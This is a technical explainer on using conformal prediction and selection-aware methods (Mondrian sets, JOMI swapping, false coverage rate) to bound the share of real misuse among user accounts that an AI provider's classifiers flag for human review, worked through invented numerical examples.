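# Can selection-aware prediction sets bound the misuse rate among accounts chosen for review?

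## Background: reviewing flagged accounts and conformal prediction

Companies that run large AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, look for customers who use them for harm, such as writing malware, running scams or planning violence. They have too many accounts to examine them all, so software scores the accounts and people examine only a small share. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds an error guarantee to the output of any predictive model, even an inaccurate one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues introduced it in the late 1990s. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single guess, and the set contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance.

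We examine whether selection-aware prediction sets can bound the share of real misuse among the accounts that reach review. The basic guarantee of conformal prediction is an average over all accounts, so it may not hold for the flagged accounts that reviewers see.

### How misuse review works

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines one review process. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They decide whether the activity breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. A limited subset is investigated in depth, and users can appeal a ban.

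Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of its Claude model. It also describes hierarchical summarisation, in which the software summarises single interactions and then analyses the summaries for problems that show only across the whole account. Some cases begin without a score. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports as a source, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside its own detection tools.

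Each account has a harm label Y, which is 1 if full review would find misuse and 0 if not. Accounts that nobody reviews have a label too, and the label includes any mistakes full review would make. The harm score is the number a classifier gives the account before review. A selection rule is a procedure that uses the available data to choose which accounts to review. "Take the 200 highest harm scores" is a selection rule, and so are an analyst's habits, even if nobody can write them down. The misuse rate among reviewed accounts is the share of them whose harm label is 1. The calibration set is a set of labelled accounts that the provider kept out of the classifier's training and uses to estimate the size of the classifier's errors.

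An invented example will serve throughout. A provider has 100,000 active accounts in a week, and 200 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. Reviewers have 200 places. The provider also holds a calibration set of 20,000 accounts, randomly drawn and fully labelled, in which one would expect about 40 harmful ones. If reviewers filled their places by lottery, they would find 0.4 harmful accounts on average; with a perfect classifier they would find all 200. The misuse rate among reviewed accounts could thus be almost anything, and the provider wants a bound on it that does not rest on trust in the classifier. (The calibration set is the generous part of the example. At 200 reviews a week, labelling it would take 100 weeks.)

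### Why a harm score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of misuse

If the harm scores are well-calibrated probabilities, averaging them over the 200 picked accounts gives a simple estimate of the misuse rate among those accounts. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) uses the standard definition of calibration, which is that among cases with predicted probability p, roughly a fraction p are positive. (This sense of "calibrated" is only loosely related to the calibration set.) Harm scores can be poorly calibrated for at least two reasons.

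One problem is overconfidence. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models judge items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were more confident than they were accurate. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.127 to 0.368 among the five models that Hu ranked. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's log-odds by a single fitted constant, cut this error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the decisions or the order of the confidence values. The same 200 items would therefore rank highest before and after the correction, though their scores would be quite different. The six models were open-weight and small by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to a large provider's classifiers.

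Not all guard models, which detect unsafe content, are overconfident. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two of them. One reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, so they are of little use for ranking. The other outputs only a label and had a calibration error of just 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

The second reason is the base rate, and it can undo even a good score. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model that compares how likely a text is if unsafe with how likely it is if safe. They convert the comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and they trained on balanced data. Under that assumption a score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". Suppose a harm score for accounts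 worked the same way. At a base rate of 0.2%, Bayes' rule gives

(9 × 0.002) / (9 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.998) ≈ 0.018,

so the account with a score of 0.9 has a 1.8% chance of being harmful. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) treats this as a case of prior probability shift: the share of each class changes while the cases within each class look the same as before. Bayes' rule corrects it, provided that second condition holds and someone knows the true base rate.

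Training data are often balanced because rare classes are hard to learn, but balancing can make the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Liu discarded majority cases to balance a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, and calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Most of that increase came from having only about 50 training cases left, but on a larger dataset with about three negatives per positive, the error still rose from 0.022 to 0.123. Refitting the scores to observed frequencies on held-out data helps. It lowered the average error from 0.061 to 0.021 for models trained with synthetic minority cases. The provider in the example could try this on its calibration set, but some 40 harmful accounts provide little data for refitting the highest scores.

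### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction works even if the harm score is not a probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats a model's output as a heuristic that may be badly wrong, and uses labelled data to measure how wrong it tends to be. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, named for its split between training data and calibration data. The user picks an error level α, say 0.1, then proceeds as follows.

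1. Train the classifier on data outside the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a possible label fits the classifier's prediction. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. With harm score h, label 0 then has nonconformity h and label 1 has nonconformity 1 − h.
3. Compute this number for each of the n calibration accounts, using its true label.
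4. Sort the n numbers and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff. The brackets mean "round up".
5. For a new account, try each label in turn and keep those whose nonconformity score is at or below the cutoff. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

In the running example, α = 0.1 and the position in step 4 is 0.9 × 20,001 = 18,000.9. This rounds up to 18,001, so the step uses the 18,001st smallest score.

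Suppose there are nine calibration accounts. Eight are harmless, with harm scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. Their true label is 0, so these are also their nonconformity scores. The ninth account is harmful, with a harm score of 0.40, so its nonconformity score is 0.60. With α = 0.1, the position in the sorted nonconformity scores is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which gives the largest of the nine, 0.60.

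Suppose a new account has a harm score of 0.9. Label 0 has nonconformity 0.9, which exceeds the cutoff, and label 1 has nonconformity 0.1, which does not, so the prediction set is {1}. If the harm score is 0.5 instead, both labels have nonconformity 0.5, which does not exceed the cutoff, so the set is {0,1}.

Nine is the smallest number of calibration accounts that gives a finite cutoff at this error level. With eight, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. The cutoff is then infinite by convention, and every account gets the prediction set {0,1}.

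### Why exchangeability gives coverage

The guarantee depends on the accounts being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) names two common ways to get exchangeable data, which are independent draws from one fixed distribution and random draws without replacement from a finite list. The running example uses the second. A lottery picks 20,000 accounts from a list of 120,000 for full labelling and leaves the other 100,000 for the week's monitoring. A calibration set of last year's accounts, or of accounts that earlier reviewers found suspicious, would generally not be exchangeable with the monitored accounts.

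The argument itself is about ranks. Take the n calibration accounts and one new account, and imagine for a moment that the new account's true label is known. That gives n + 1 nonconformity scores, all from the same fixed formula. Because every ordering is equally likely, the new account's score is as likely to be the smallest as the largest, or to hold any rank in between. Its chance of being among the k smallest is k/(n+1), and ties can only raise that. With k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉,

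k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Step 4 takes the cutoff from the n calibration scores alone, while the rank argument uses all n + 1 scores, but the new score is at or below the cutoff exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1. If it is among the k smallest, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the cutoff, which is the k-th smallest calibration score, is at least as large as the new score. If it is not, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds the cutoff. The prediction set therefore contains the new account's true label with probability at least 1 − α, a guarantee called marginal coverage.

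In the nine-account case, the new score exceeds the cutoff only if it is the largest of the ten scores. If there are no ties, the chance of this is exactly one in ten.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, although the prediction sets will then be uninformative. It does require keeping the calibration accounts out of training. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model tends to overfit the cases it trained on, which would make their nonconformity scores, and therefore the cutoff, too low. If no scores are tied, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which is 90.005% for 20,000 calibration accounts and a 90% target (α = 0.1).

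"Marginal" means that coverage is averaged over two things. The first is the draw of the calibration set. With any one calibration set, true coverage may be somewhat above or below 90%. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With nine calibration accounts, there is a 13% chance that coverage is below 80%. With 1,000, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With 20,000, it will almost always be within about half a percentage point of 90%, so a large calibration set mostly removes this variation.

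The guarantee also averages over accounts, and more data do not remove this limitation. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the true label in the large group and never in the small one, overall coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. Accounts at the top of a harm-score list are a small group of this kind, and Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Confidence on the Focal* that selection breaks the exchangeability the guarantee requires.

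### The four possible sets

A yes-or-no harm label allows only four prediction sets. The table shows which harm scores produce each set under the 0.60 cutoff from the nine-account case and under a tighter cutoff of 0.30.

| Prediction set | Harm scores, cutoff 0.60 | Harm scores, cutoff 0.30 | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | below 0.40 | 0.30 or less | Only "harmless" fits the prediction well enough |
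| {1} | above 0.60 | 0.70 or more | Only "misuse" fits the prediction well enough |
| {0,1} | 0.40 to 0.60 | none | Nothing about the label; the set is always right |
| empty | none | between 0.30 and 0.70 | Neither label fits; the set is always wrong |

In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) treat the two uninformative sets as two ways of declining to predict. They interpret {0,1} as ambiguity, where the classifier cannot separate the labels, and the empty set as novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the data. This distinction would be useful in misuse review, since a novel case might be a new kind of attack.

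With the nonconformity score used here, though, it is doubtful that an empty set means the account is novel. The same account, with a harm score of 0.5, gets {0,1} under the loose cutoff and the empty set under the tight one. A single cutoff also cannot produce both kinds of set. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports an example from a breast cancer dataset, where almost 19% of the prediction sets were empty and none held both labels. A reviewer who sees an empty set should probably treat it as "unclear" unless the nonconformity score measures more directly how unusual an account is.

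Coverage counts {0,1} as a success, so a high figure may contain very little information. Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, gives an extreme case: 950 sets with both labels and 50 empty ones have 95% coverage and do not classify anything. Krstajic also lists four quite different outcomes that all have 86% coverage:

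- 86% both labels, 14% empty
- 50% both labels, 36% correct single labels, 10% false single labels, 4% empty
- 15% both labels, 71% correct single labels, 2% false single labels, 12% empty
- 86% correct single labels, 14% false single labels

A reviewer would act on single-label sets, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues stress that the error rate of these sets needs a separate calculation. Empty sets are always errors and {0,1} sets never are, so the number of errors among single-label sets is the total number of errors minus the number of empty sets. Dividing this by the number of single-label sets gives their error rate. Krstajic's first outcome has no single-label sets. In the other three, their error rate is about 22%, 3% and 14%.

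## Why a guarantee for all accounts can fail for the selected ones

Suppose the provider in the running example gives every one of its 100,000 accounts the prediction set {0}. This is correct for the 99,800 harmless accounts, so coverage is 99.8%. Reviewers then examine the 200 accounts with the highest harm scores and find that 130 are harmful. The set {0} is wrong for those 130, so coverage among the reviewed accounts is only 35%. Coverage among the unreviewed accounts is 99.93%, and there are so many of them that the failure barely affects the average.

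Split conformal prediction can produce exactly these sets. Its guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, including one that ignores the classifier and gives 0 to label 0 and 1 to label 1. About 19,960 of the 20,000 calibration accounts are harmless, so their nonconformity is 0. At an error level of 1%, the cutoff is the 19,801st smallest value, which is 0, so each set contains only label 0.

A more sensible nonconformity score does not remove the problem. The usual one is based on the harm score. At α = 0.1, the cutoff on the harm score might be 0.001, because nearly all accounts have tiny scores and about one in ten exceeds that value. The 200 reviewed accounts are all far above it, so label 0 drops out of all 200 sets, including those of the 70 harmless accounts. Coverage on the review list can therefore be at most 65%, even though marginal coverage is still 90%. *Selective Conformal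 Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for house prices, with 61.51% coverage among the selected houses at a nominal 90%.

### The winner's curse

Selection also distorts the predicted amount of harm. A harm score reflects an account's real chance of misuse plus some error, and a rule that picks the highest scores tends to pick accounts whose error is positive. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value the most.

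In a small example, 100 of the provider's accounts each have an 80% chance of being harmful, given everything the provider knows about them, and another 200 each have a 50% chance. The classifier scores half of each group 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, so its errors cancel within each group. The remaining 20 harmful accounts look ordinary and have harm scores below 0.01.

| Accounts | Chance of misuse | Harm score | On the review list? | Sum of harm scores | Expected number harmful |
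|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | yes | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | yes | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | no | 30 | 50 |

The harm scores of all 300 accounts add up to 180, which is also the expected number of harmful accounts. The scores of the 200 accounts on the review list add up to 150, but only 130 of those accounts are expected to be harmful. The provider would therefore predict a misuse rate of 75% and find a rate of about 65%. The gap comes entirely from the accounts with a 50% chance of being harmful, because only the half whose scores are too high reach the list. All the accounts with an 80% chance reach it, so their errors cancel.

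Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the extreme case where only the single highest of N scores wins. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the winning score is on average too high by

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N,

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With λ = 0.5, the overestimate is about 1.1 standard deviations of the error for 10 candidates and about 2.3 for 1,000. Harm scores are not normally distributed, so these figures do not carry over to misuse review. The two tendencies probably do: the curse gets worse with more candidates and with noisier scores.

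Selection can distort estimates even when candidates don't compete with each other. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a single candidate whose true value is one standard error below the bar for acceptance. Its measured value is right on average, but the measurements that clear the bar are too high by an average of about 1.53 standard errors. A rule such as "review every account above 0.9" can therefore produce the same distortion as selecting from a ranked list.

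*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of the winner's curse. One compares the winning estimate with the winner's own true value, and another compares it with the true value of the best option. The first definition is the relevant one here because the provider wants to know how many of the accounts it picked are harmful, whether or not they were the best 200 to pick.

Refitting the scores to observed frequencies would close this gap if the fit were exact at every score. But the calibration set would contain only about 20 accounts with a score of 0.7 and about 10 with a score of 1.0, which is too few to expect an exact fit.

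A model that is well calibrated on average can still mislead when its predictions are used to make selections. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates matching refugees to cities, using data designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard evaluation, which uses a predictive model to fill in unobserved outcomes, still showed employment gains of around 60%. The paper also constructs examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large, even though the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated and separate data are used for choosing and evaluating. Its models have to predict the results of placements that never happened, which is harder than scoring accounts as they are. The problem still seems relevant to misuse review, because an optimiser that picks accounts can also pick those with the largest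 model errors.

The winner's curse and the loss of coverage are closely connected because a harmless account reaches the review list only if its harm score is unusually high, and a high harm score means a high nonconformity score for a harmless account. With the cutoff of 0.001, the 50 accounts in the table with a score of 1.0 get the set {1}, which is right for about 40 of them. The other 150 accounts on the list get the empty set. Coverage on the list is about 20%, even lower than if every account had the set {0}.

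### Four other guarantees

Several guarantees could replace marginal coverage. For account j, X_j denotes its features (everything the provider knows about it before review), Y_j its harm label, and C_j its prediction set. S denotes the review list, the set of accounts that the selection rule picks.

Feature-conditional coverage is the most demanding. It requires, for almost every possible combination of features x,

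P(Y_j ∈ C_j | X_j = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Selection-conditional coverage requires the same only for accounts on the list. In its weak form, this is

P(Y_j ∈ C_j | j ∈ S) ≥ 1 − α.

The strong form adds a condition on the list as a whole:

P(Y_j ∈ C_j | j ∈ S and S ∈ 𝔖) ≥ 1 − α.

Here 𝔖 is a collection of possible review lists that the user specifies in advance, which Jin and Ren call a selection taxonomy. It might contain all lists of exactly 200 accounts, or just one list. If it contains every possible list, the extra condition always holds, so the strong form is the same as the weak one.

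The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected share of wrong sets on the list:

FCR = E[ (number of accounts on the list whose sets miss the label) / (length of the list) ],

where an empty list counts as zero. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced it in 2005 for confidence intervals, and Bao and colleagues define it for conformal prediction sets.

### Why feature-conditional coverage is out of reach

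*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug is expected to lower their blood pressure. Patients would presumably want a 95% guarantee to hold for people with their own age, family history and symptoms, not just on average over all patients.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee feature-conditional coverage and still return informative sets. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that prediction intervals with this guarantee would need infinite expected length for a numerical outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that also applies to yes-or-no labels. If a method has feature-conditional coverage at level 1 − α for every possible distribution of the data, and no single combination of features has positive probability,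 then the method must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the features are.

For harm labels and α = 0.1, the set must include each of labels 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time. It must therefore be {0,1} at least 80% of the time, even for an obviously harmless account. The provider could meet the same requirement without data by returning {0,1} 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise.

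The proof compares two nearly identical worlds at any combination of features x, for instance those of an obviously harmless account. In the original world, these features have probability zero. The altered world is the same except that one account in a billion has exactly these features and is harmful. Practically every account with features x in the altered world is therefore harmful, so coverage at x requires label 1 to be in the set at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 20,000 calibration accounts has at most a 0.002% chance of containing any of the added accounts. The calibration data therefore almost always look the same in both worlds, and the method returns the same set at x. So label 1 must be in the set at least about 90% of the time in the original world too, and making the added accounts rarer brings this bound as close to 90% as one likes.

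This argument applies only when the features are so detailed that they almost never repeat, as seems true of an account's full history. If the provider recorded only whether an account is free or paid, it could calculate a separate cutoff for each type and have coverage within both. That would be coverage given the exact features, which is possible here because the features have only two possible values.

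Barber and colleagues also consider the weaker requirement of coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the error rate over all accounts at or below αδ. The error rate in any such group is then at most α, even if every error falls inside it. For groups the size of the review list, δ is 0.002, so 90% coverage within the group requires 99.98% coverage overall.

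In the running example, the cutoff would then be the fourth-largest of the 20,000 nonconformity scores in the calibration set. On average, the calibration set would contain about four accounts like the 20 harmful ones that look ordinary. Each would have a nonconformity score above 0.99, so the cutoff would typically be about that high. Every account with a harm score between 0.01 and 0.99 would get {0,1}, including 150 of the 200 on the review list. For numerical outcomes and continuous features, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude one.

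Current research therefore mostly aims for approximate guarantees. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) splits the remaining error into three parts, which come from estimating the nonconformity score, from having a limited calibration set, and from the difference between the cutoff the method uses and the right one for the case at hand. Its bounds need assumptions about the data, for example that the scores do not depend too much on any single observation.

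Selection-conditional coverage requires much less than feature-conditional coverage, since it averages over the accounts on the list. Jin and Ren show that it can be achieved in finite samples for many selection rules, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Feature-conditional coverage implies selection-conditional coverage if the accounts are independent and the selection rule uses only the features of the monitored accounts, but this may not hold if the rule also uses calibration labels.

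### How weak coverage, strong coverage and FCR relate

Jin and Ren prove that strong coverage implies weak coverage. Suppose the provider sorts all possible review lists into non-overlapping taxonomies, for example by length, and strong coverage of at least 90% holds for each. Weak coverage is a weighted average of these coverage rates, so it is also at least 90%.

Strong coverage also keeps the FCR at or below α, provided that each taxonomy contains lists of only one length. In weeks when the list has r accounts, each account on it has a chance of at most α of getting a wrong set, so the expected number of wrong sets is at most αr, and their expected share of the list is at most α. In the running example, the list always has 200 accounts, so conditioning on its length changes nothing, and weak coverage is enough to control the FCR.

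If the length of the list varies, weak coverage may not be enough to keep the FCR at or below α. Jin and Ren give a counterexample with two accounts, which can be described as eleven typical weeks at α = 0.1. In nine weeks the rule picks both accounts, and both get a set that contains every label and is always right. In one of the other weeks it picks only account A, and in the last it picks only account B. An account picked alone gets the empty set, which is always wrong. Each account is on the list in ten weeks and has a wrong set in one of them, so weak coverage is exactly 90%. But the share of wrong sets is 0% in nine weeks and 100% in two, so the FCR is 2/11, or about 18%.

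Weak coverage gives each reviewed account equal weight, while the FCR gives each week equal weight, so an error on a short list counts for more in the FCR. This could matter in misuse review if a fixed threshold flags thousands of obvious cases during a wave of spam and only a few doubtful ones in a quiet week.

A low FCR can also be meaningless, most clearly when there is only one new account. The list then contains either that account or nothing, and an empty list counts as having zero error. The FCR is therefore the probability that the rule selects the account and its prediction set is wrong. This is at most the probability that the set is wrong, so every method with marginal coverage satisfies the bound without accounting for selection.

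Suppose a provider checks accounts one at a time as they become active, gives each the set {0} and flags one in 500. If 65% of the flagged accounts are harmful, then 65% of the flagged accounts have wrong sets, but the FCR is only 0.002 × 0.65 = 0.13% because it counts as zero each time no account is flagged. If the provider instead picks 200 accounts from a batch of 100,000, the list is never empty, and the same sets have an FCR of 65%.

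### The review manager and the account holder

A review manager wants to know how many of this week's 200 prediction sets are wrong. The FCR is the closest measure of this. If it is at most 10%, the manager can expect no more than 20 wrong sets in an average week, though a particular week may be much worse. Some managers may care more about the total over a year than the average weekly share. If the lists vary in length, weak coverage suits them better, because it limits the expected number of wrong sets to a share α of the expected number of reviews. Both are error rates for prediction sets, not misuse rates.

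The holder of an account on the list instead wants to know how likely the account's set is to be wrong, given what the account did. Only feature-conditional coverage would bound that probability. It is probably also impossible to give an informative range for the account's exact chance of misuse. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean, which for a yes-or-no label is the chance of a "yes" given the features.

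Selection-conditional coverage is an average over everyone on the list, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose coverage on the list of 200 is 90%, so 20 sets are wrong. All 20 could belong to the 70 harmless accounts, and then 29% of harmless account holders would have a set that wrongly excludes "harmless". If those 20 were also the only security researchers on the list, whose legitimate work with malware looks like an attack, coverage for security researchers would be zero.

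## How Mondrian sets and swapping restore coverage after selection

Mondrian conformal prediction calculates a separate cutoff for each group that a provider can define before it looks at harm scores, such as free and paid accounts. Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman introduced it in 2003. Algorithmic Learning in Random World's *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, a web page that Vovk maintained, describes it as a simple modification of the original method with better conditional properties. According to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, the name is a tribute to the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known pictures consist of rectangles.

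Accounts chosen for review are a harder case because the data determine which ones are chosen. The Mondrian method can handle a fixed threshold on the harm score, but usually not a rule that ranks monitored accounts against each other. Jin and Ren's Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference (JOMI) handles such rules by swapping accounts and rerunning the rule.

### Separate cutoffs for separate categories

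Suppose 2,000 of the provider's 20,000 calibration accounts belong to businesses and 18,000 to consumers. With a single cutoff at α = 0.1, about 2,000 calibration accounts have nonconformity scores above it. If 600 of these are business accounts, the error rate is 30% for businesses and just under 8% for consumers, even though it is 10% overall. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which documents a software library for conformal prediction, recounts a real case from digit recognition in which the overall error rate was close to the intended 5% but the rate for the digit 5 was 11.7%.

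The Mondrian method sorts the two groups' scores separately. The business cutoff is the 1,801st smallest of 2,000 scores, since 0.9 × 2,001 = 1,800.9, and the consumer cutoff is the 16,201st smallest of 18,000. Each new account gets the cutoff for its group.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α in every category that has a positive probability. Their proof relies on the accounts within a category remaining exchangeable. Even when we know which accounts are business accounts, every ordering of those accounts is equally likely, so the rank argument for split conformal prediction works within the category.

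Categories can also depend on the label. The provider doesn't know a new account's label, so it tries both, comparing label 1 only with the 40 or so harmful calibration accounts and label 0 only with the harmless ones. The sets then contain the true label for at least 90% of harmful accounts and at least 90% of harmless ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this requires roughly 1/α examples of each label. Forty harmful accounts are enough at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the position in the sorted list would be 0.99 × 41, which rounds up to 41. The list has only 40 scores, so every account's set would contain label 1.

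### A fixed threshold as a category

A provider that reviews every account with a harm score above a fixed threshold can treat "above the threshold" as a category. In the running example, a threshold of 0.55 would pick the same 200 accounts as before, 50 with a score of 1.0, 100 with 0.7 and 50 with 0.6. The calibration set is a fifth the size of the monitored batch, so it should contain about 40 accounts above the threshold:

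| Harm score | Harmful accounts | Their nonconformity | Harmless accounts | Their nonconformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 0.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 |

At α = 0.1 the cutoff is the 37th smallest of these 40 nonconformity scores, which is 0.7. The 50 reviewed accounts with a harm score of 1.0 get the set {1}, which is right for about 40 of them. The other 150 get {0,1}, which is always right. Coverage on the review list is therefore about 95%, up from about 20% with the cutoff for all accounts. But three quarters of the sets now give no information about the label.

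A single cutoff strict enough for 99.98% coverage over all accounts produces the same sets here, but the two methods differ at higher error levels. At α = 0.35, the category's own cutoff drops to 0.6, so the 100 accounts with a harm score of 0.7 also get {1}, while the strict single cutoff still gives them {0,1}.

Ten of the 70 harmless accounts on the list get the set {1}, an error rate of 14%, which is somewhat worse than the average. The provider could protect harmless account holders by grouping calibration accounts by label as well as by threshold. It would then compare label 0 only with the 14 harmless calibration accounts above 0.55, and label 1 only with the 26 harmful ones. The cutoffs become 1.0 for label 0 and 0.4 for label 1. Neither cutoff excludes a label for any account, so all 200 accounts get {0,1}.

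Small categories also make coverage less predictable, because its Beta distribution now depends on about 40 accounts instead of 20,000. For independent draws without ties, true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points and about a 3% chance of being below 80%.

### Why "selected" may not be a category

The Mondrian method requires the function that assigns categories to treat all n + 1 accounts symmetrically, meaning the n calibration accounts and the new one. If the accounts change places, each must keep its category. For a selection rule I and a dataset D, Angelopoulos and colleagues write this as

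σ(i) ∈ I(D) ⟺ i ∈ I(D_σ),

where σ is any reordering and D_σ is the dataset after it, with the account from position σ(i) now in position i. A fixed threshold meets this condition. So does a rule that pools the new account with the calibration accounts and picks the k highest harm scores from the pool. In both cases "selected" is a category like any other, and the cutoff comes from the selected calibration accounts.

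Review rules often compare monitored accounts with each other, while calibration accounts do not compete for review places. Suppose two monitored accounts have harm scores of 0.60 and 0.50, and there is one review place. The rule picks the account with 0.60. The provider then has to decide whether a calibration account with a score of 0.55 counts as selected. A natural test is whether it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring account on the review list. It fails this test because the only account on the list scored 0.60.

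If the accounts with scores of 0.55 and 0.60 change places, the monitored accounts have scores of 0.55 and 0.50, so the rule picks the one with 0.55. This account was "not selected" before the swap, and only its position has changed. The natural test is therefore not symmetric.

This can reduce coverage to zero. With one review place, the account under review has the lowest harm score in its comparison group, because every calibration account that passes the test scores at least as high. If all accounts near the top of the ranking are harmful, this low harm score gives the account under review the highest nonconformity score in the group. When at least nine calibration accounts pass the test and there are no ties, the prediction set at α = 0.1 always excludes the true label, 1.

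### The swap

JOMI instead tests whether the rule would have picked this calibration account if it had been in the monitored account's place. In the example, it would have, because 0.55 is higher than 0.50.

Let i be a calibration account and j a monitored account that the rule picked. V(x, y) is the nonconformity score of label y for an account with features x, and V_i is the score of calibration account i with its true label. The procedure for account j is as follows.

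1. Take a possible label y and treat it as the label of account j. Statisticians call this imputing the label.
2. Swap account j with calibration account i. Account i moves into position j among the monitored accounts, where the rule can see its features but not its label. Account j moves into the calibration set with the label y.
3. Rerun the selection rule on the swapped data.
4. Keep i if the rule picks whichever account is now in position j.
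5. Do the same for every other calibration account. The ones kept are the reference set for y.
6. Calculate a cutoff from the reference set, and put y in the prediction set if V(X_j, y) is at or below it.
7. Repeat all this for the other labels.

In symbols, let S^(i↔j)(y) be the review list after the swap. The reference set is

R_j(y) = { i : j ∈ S^(i↔j)(y) and S^(i↔j)(y) ∈ 𝔖 },

where 𝔖 is the selection taxonomy. For weak coverage, the second requirement always holds. The prediction set is

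C_j = { y : V(X_j, y) ≤ Quantile(1 − α; {V_i : i ∈ R_j(y)} ∪ {+∞}) }.

This quantile is the cutoff from split conformal prediction, calculated from the reference set instead of the whole calibration set.

### Two labels, two reference sets

A harm label has two values, so the provider only needs to check y = 0 and y = 1. The reference sets for these two values can differ if the selection rule uses calibration labels.

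Suppose the rule is to review every monitored account whose harm score exceeds that of every harmless calibration account. There are six calibration accounts, three harmful and three harmless, and the highest score among the harmless ones is 0.60. Monitored account j scores 0.80, so the rule selects it. The table shows what happens when each calibration account swaps places with account j.

| Calibration account | Highest harmless score after the swap, y = 0 | Kept? | Highest harmless score after the swap, y = 1 | Kept? |
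|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, harmful | 0.80 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.85, harmful | 0.80 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.65, harmful | 0.80 | no | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.60, harmless | 0.80 | no | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.30, harmless | 0.80 | no | 0.60 | no |
| 0.10, harmless | 0.80 | no | 0.60 | no |

If account j is harmless, moving it into the calibration set raises the threshold to 0.80, and only two accounts pass. If it is harmful, the threshold stays at 0.60, or falls to 0.30 when the harmless account with a score of 0.60 leaves the calibration set. Four accounts then enter the reference set.

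With so few accounts, an informative set requires a very loose error level of α = 0.4. For label 0, the reference scores are 0.05 and 0.15, and the cutoff is the second smallest, 0.15. Account j's nonconformity for this label is 0.80, which is above the cutoff, so label 0 is excluded. For label 1, the reference scores are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60, and the cutoff is the third smallest, 0.35. Account j's nonconformity is 0.20, which is below the cutoff, so label 1 stays and the prediction set is {1}. At α = 0.1, both cutoffs would be infinite and the set would be {0,1}.

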